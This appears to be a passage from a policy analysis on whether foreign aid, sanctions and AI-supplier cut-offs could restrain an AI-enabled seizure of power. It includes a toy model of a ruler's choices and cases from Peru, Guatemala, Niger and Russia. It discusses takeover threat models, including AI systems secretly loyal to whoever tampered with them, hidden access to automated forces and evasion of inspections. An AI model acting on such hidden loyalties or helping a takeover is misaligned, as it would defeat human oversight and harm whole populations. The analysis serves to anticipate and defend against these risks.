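Randrianirina has so far met his neighbours' demands on paper. In January 2026 the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the regional bloc, asked for a road map before March and threatened diplomatic isolation (Benin Web TV, *Madagascar : la CENI fixe un référendum en juin*, 2026). He delivered one on 28 February. The electoral commission then proposed a constitutional referendum in June 2027 and a presidential election that October.

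Nobody had made those dates official by 10 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). The national consultation that is supposed to come first was running late, but the draft budget for 2027 included money for both votes.

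## Whether outside pressure could discipline an AI-enabled seizure of power

No government has yet fallen to a takeover that relied on AI, so nobody has studied how foreign pressure would affect one. Any answer is an inference from ordinary coups, sanctions and the trade in AI technology.

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group takes over a state by using AI systems for work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that even dictators need soldiers to use force for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. If AI systems more capable than top human experts could do this work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might seize power almost alone, even in an established democracy.

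AI systems might openly obey one leader, or secretly serve somebody who had tampered with them. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. These scenarios assume AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the report came out.

Davidson and his co-authors write that a ruler with advanced enough AI might stay in power indefinitely, but that if he controlled only one country, foreign governments could stop him from making his rule permanent. They are less hopeful about a takeover in the country that leads the world in AI, because its new ruler might dominate other countries.

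Davidson was gloomier in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that allies and adversaries might step in if a small group began to take over the United States. Davidson called this "one of the less convincing objections" to his scenario. He said sanctions rarely restore democracy even when soldiers seize power in weak countries without nuclear weapons. Wiblin replied that foreign governments would have a stronger reason to act at once if they expected the takeover to be permanent. Davidson agreed that they would care more about the United States, but thought its economic and military power would make intervention much harder.

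Davidson is a little too pessimistic about ordinary coups, since most of those in the 15 years after the Cold War led to elections and some led to democracy. But donors were responsible for only part of these outcomes, and most of the cases were in poor countries.

### What donors could rely on

Donors had the most influence when they could see that someone had seized power and when the new ruler needed money they controlled. They also had to agree on what to ask for and have time to bargain while he was still trying to win over the army. An AI-enabled seizure could undermine each of these conditions, though not in every country.

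When a soldier announces on the radio that he has taken over, foreign governments know when the coup happened and who is responsible. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson contrasts this with an "executive coup", his name for a self-coup, which usually happens gradually. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades. Most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, but it is hard to say when it changed. He expects AI to make executive coups in particular more likely. A leader with an obedient automated army might never have to use it, because opponents who knew about it would probably give way.

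The anti-coup rules may not apply to such a leader, since the American clause covers only the removal of a head of government. The clause also might not cover a company executive who used his own robots, because it requires the military to play a decisive role. The African and inter-American rules are broader, but member governments would still have to agree that a gradual takeover had gone too far.

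Foreign governments have sometimes punished sitting leaders. In April 1992 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed congress with the army's support. The United States suspended most of its aid, the Organization of American States invoked Resolution 1080, and within weeks Fujimori promised to let voters choose a new congress. His supporters won a majority that November, and he ruled until 2000. When President Jorge Serrano tried something similar in Guatemala in 1993, the United States threatened to withdraw the country's trade benefits. Business leaders and the constitutional court opposed him, the army withdrew its support, and he was out of office in about a week.

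Both leaders acted openly and on a single day, which made it easy to respond. Serrano also fell because Guatemalans with something to lose stopped cooperating with him. Foreign pressure often works through such people, so a ruler who had replaced them with AI would have less to fear from that pressure.

AI could also ease a ruler's money problems. Automated forces and offices don't need salaries, although they do need electricity, spare parts and computing power. Davidson and his co-authors compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, because neither depends much on what ordinary citizens earn. That comparison applies to countries with large AI industries, whereas a poor country that rents its AI from abroad would have a new import to pay for.

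Delay would probably help the ruler. In the first months he would still need human soldiers, engineers and officials, and foreign pressure could influence all of them. Later he could replace even his closest allies with AI. Military governments in Mali and Niger have used long transition periods to put off elections. A ruler who persuaded foreign mediators to accept a three-year transition could use the time to automate his army, and their threats would then matter less when the deadline came.

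### What happens in the model

In Goemans and Marinov's model, a coup leader calls an election if it is worth more to him than his chance of staying in power without one. AI would raise that chance, mainly by making disobedience less of a threat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over institutions, describes two ways the police and the army now restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it antagonises them or harms the people they come from, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and better surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grow.

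The next table extends the earlier invented example, in which an election is worth 0.4 to the leader. In this version, AI raises his chance of staying in power from 0.7 to 0.9 when nobody presses him to leave.

| Situation | Chance of staying without pressure | Chance under pressure | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| He relies on soldiers and officials | 0.7 | 0.3 | Election |
| He relies on AI, and the threat costs him as much as before | 0.9 | 0.5 | Stays |
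| He relies on AI, and the threat costs him half as much | 0.9 | 0.7 | Stays |
| He relies on imported AI, and suppliers cut it off as well | 0.9 | 0.2 | Election |

In the second row, donors do the same damage as in the first, but it is no longer enough. The threat also does less to deter the coup. With an even chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.25 to the plotter, the same as the status quo, so he could go either way. If AI also raises his chance of success to 0.7, an attempt is worth 0.35, and he goes ahead.

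The last row shows how a ruler could become more vulnerable. He loses 0.4 from the donors' threat, the 0.2 that AI had added, and a further 0.1 because he has dismissed soldiers he now needs. A cautious ruler would foresee this and keep some of his soldiers, or refuse to depend on foreign AI.

AI could also make an election much safer for him. Davidson and his co-authors describe a leader who uses superior AI for campaign strategy and targeted messages, and wins by a landslide. If he had a 90 per cent chance of winning, an election would be worth 0.94 to him, more than staying in power without one, so he would call one even if no foreign government asked for it. The coup leaders of Gabon and Guinea won their elections without such help.

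Outsiders would therefore have to demand more than an election. An elected successor might not control the army if its AI systems still obeyed the old ruler, and secret loyalties may be very hard to detect. Foreign governments would need inspectors with access to the systems, which no coup government has ever had to grant. A ruler would also find it much easier to cheat on inspections than on a promise to hold an election by a certain date.

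### A poor country that imports its AI

Suppose a general takes over an aid-dependent country like Niger and tries to keep power with foreign drones and surveillance software. Most of the old pressure would still apply, because he would need money for hospitals, schools and any remaining soldiers, and donors could offer to restore aid after an election.

His suppliers would also have some influence. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that tech companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or AI models in a dispute. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that AI has far fewer suppliers than most traded goods, and that in some cases one person can grant or withdraw access. Its example is Elon Musk, who could affect fighting in Ukraine by switching his Starlink satellite internet service on or off. The journal also warns that the countries where AI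 companies are based may force them to serve official policy.

How quickly a cut-off would hurt depends on what the supplier provides. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close a customer's account within minutes. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can do the same, though the customer may have copied his data elsewhere. A chipmaker can refuse to send new chips, but those already installed will usually keep working for years. A drone maker that didn't build in a way to disable its drones remotely can withhold only parts and updates.

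Recent cut-offs show that companies can withdraw services quickly, but customers can often get around the loss. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Staff lost access to their email, Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. That September Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists revealed that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the data.

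Neither case involved a coup, and Microsoft wasn't asking anyone to give up power. An oil refiner or an intelligence unit can manage without a particular service for a few weeks, but a ruler who relied on one company's systems to stop a mutiny might be overthrown in a single night if they were cut off. The threat of a cutoff would be strongest during a mutiny, but carrying it out might also cause fighting in the capital, so many governments would hesitate to ask a supplier to do it.

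Suppliers could do more by setting terms in advance. Davidson and his co-authors recommend contracts that restrict how governments can use AI, and models that refuse to help with a coup. A government can't change such a contract on its own. If a company refused to serve any government that took power by force, a plotter would have to expect to lose the systems from his first day in office. This would also avoid the delay of deciding whether a coup has taken place. But it would give private companies a lot of power over foreign governments, and they might cut off a legitimate one by mistake.

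### When another supplier steps in

The threat of a cut-off works only if the ruler can't replace what he loses. Coup leaders have found other patrons for money and soldiers, and they could look for one for AI, with China the obvious candidate. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China needs access to foreign markets to profit from more than its AI models. A Chinese company that wanted access to such a market would have little reason to insist on an election first.

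A rival supplier of military force may be more useful to a ruler than a rival aid donor. A few hundred Russian troops were enough to help Niger's junta defeat the mutiny of August 2026. Automated forces from abroad might help put down mutinies in more places at once, and they wouldn't share the local army's grievances.

The ruler would still be taking a risk, because he would depend on whoever supplied the systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the wider consequences of rapid AI progress, warns that foreign enemies or the companies that build automated forces could gain control of them through hidden access. A patron with such access could demand a great deal from the ruler, but it would probably ask for minerals, bases or votes at the United Nations rather than an election.

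Governments have begun to organise AI suppliers into blocs. Fifteen countries have signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argues that the arrangement excludes outsiders and also gives leverage over members, because they come to depend on a shared supply chain. Such a bloc could threaten a member whose leader seized power, but it would have less leverage over a country outside it. The United States might also prefer to keep a friendly ruler in the bloc, as it did during the Cold War.

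Chip controls are the largest real test of supplier pressure, although they serve a different purpose. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow China's military and technological progress. In April 2025 it also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

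The controls made advanced chips scarcer in China, but Chinese companies kept producing strong models, and their government discouraged them from buying the H20 even after it became available. The American government also reversed its policy twice within a year, partly because Nvidia was losing sales. A coup leader who saw this would have some reason to doubt that a chip ban would last. A small country couldn't copy China's response, though, because it has no chip industry.

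Open-weight models limit this kind of pressure further. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't take it back. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. On that estimate, a ruler cut off from the best closed model could switch to a slightly worse open-weight model immediately and have an equally good replacement in about four months. He might not need the best model, since sorting through intercepted messages is much easier than designing weapons.

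A ruler using an open model would still need computers to run it, and people or machines to maintain them. A four-month delay could also matter more if AI progress speeds up. Davidson and his co-authors argue that even a short delay could then mean an enormous difference in ability, and they expect developers to keep the most dangerous military and hacking capabilities from the public. Open models therefore weaken outside pressure more when a ruler wants AI for surveillance and routine administration than when he needs the most advanced systems to stay in power.

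### A country that leads in AI

Outsiders cannot use aid to put pressure on the United States or China. Foreign governments would have to rely on sanctions, which have a poor record of changing who rules a large country. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Western governments stopped selling China arms and the World Bank suspended most new loans. Much of the economic pressure ended within a few years, and in 1994 President Clinton stopped making China's trade terms depend on human rights.

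Russia faced much heavier sanctions after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from the main international payment network. The economy shrank by 1 to 2 per cent that year and grew by about 4 per cent the next, helped by military spending and by oil sales to China and India. The sanctions deprived Russia of money and technology, but President Putin neither ended the war nor lost power. He was already well entrenched, so sanctions may have more effect on a ruler in his first weeks.

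South Africa is a more encouraging case. Foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans in 1985, and the United States imposed broad sanctions the next year. The government released Nelson Mandela in 1990 and held the first election open to all races in 1994. Historians disagree about how much the sanctions contributed, because the government also faced strikes and mass protests at home, and the end of the Cold War removed its fear of a Soviet-backed enemy. The strikes put pressure on the government because the economy couldn't run without black workers. A government with enough AI and robots could have withstood the strikes for longer.

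The United States would be harder to punish than any of these countries. It produces about a quarter of the world's output, so sanctions would badly hurt whoever imposed them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI could increase this share much further, and cited the British Empire's rise from 1 per cent of world output in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900 as a comparison. If American output grew as much relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce nearly three quarters of the total. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and the comparison depends on AI producing a similar rise much faster.

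Even the United States, the leading country in AI, currently needs foreign suppliers. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, American AI companies depend on Taiwan to make their chips, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for the machines that print circuits, and Japan for specialty chemicals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. If these suppliers stopped deliveries together, they could slow a new American ruler's plans to expand his computing power.

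The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines would find it very hard to halt deliveries to a ruler who had seized power in the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and the Dutch machines contain American parts. The ruler could threaten each country separately while his existing data centres kept running. A halt would matter more if he needed several more generations of chips to secure his position than if the systems that brought him to power were enough to keep him there.

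Rival powers might consider force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that some leaders may take preventive action if they fear that another state will use AI to gain a monopoly on power. This supports Wiblin's argument that a lasting takeover would give outsiders an unusually strong reason to intervene. But a rival would fear such a monopoly whether or not the state was a democracy, and might stop pressing once it felt safe. Threats of attack could also help the person trying to seize power, because governments tend to grant emergency powers and deploy weapons with less scrutiny when they expect a war.

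### Pressure before the takeover

Outside pressure looks more promising while a plotter still needs other people's help. Before Brazil's 2022 election, American officials repeatedly told the country's generals and politicians to respect the result. President Jair Bolsonaro lost, and the heads of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to support a plan to keep him in office. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup. The officers may well have refused without any American warning, but foreign governments still had ways to reward or punish them, even though Brazil is a large economy that doesn't depend on aid.

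The threat of losing American training or being unable to travel wouldn't deter an automated army. Foreign governments would have to warn the people who decide whom the systems obey, and do so before the systems were in place. They might find allies among officers, company employees and legislators, who all stand to lose influence if one person gains control of the army's AI.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest giving other countries a formal role at that stage. Allied governments could help oversee a national AI project, and trusted foreign officials could have access to some of the capabilities its leaders have. They also suggest supporting advanced AI development and chip supply in several countries, so that no single government controls everything.

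Their precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain got this veto while the Americans still wanted its help with the bomb. Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948.
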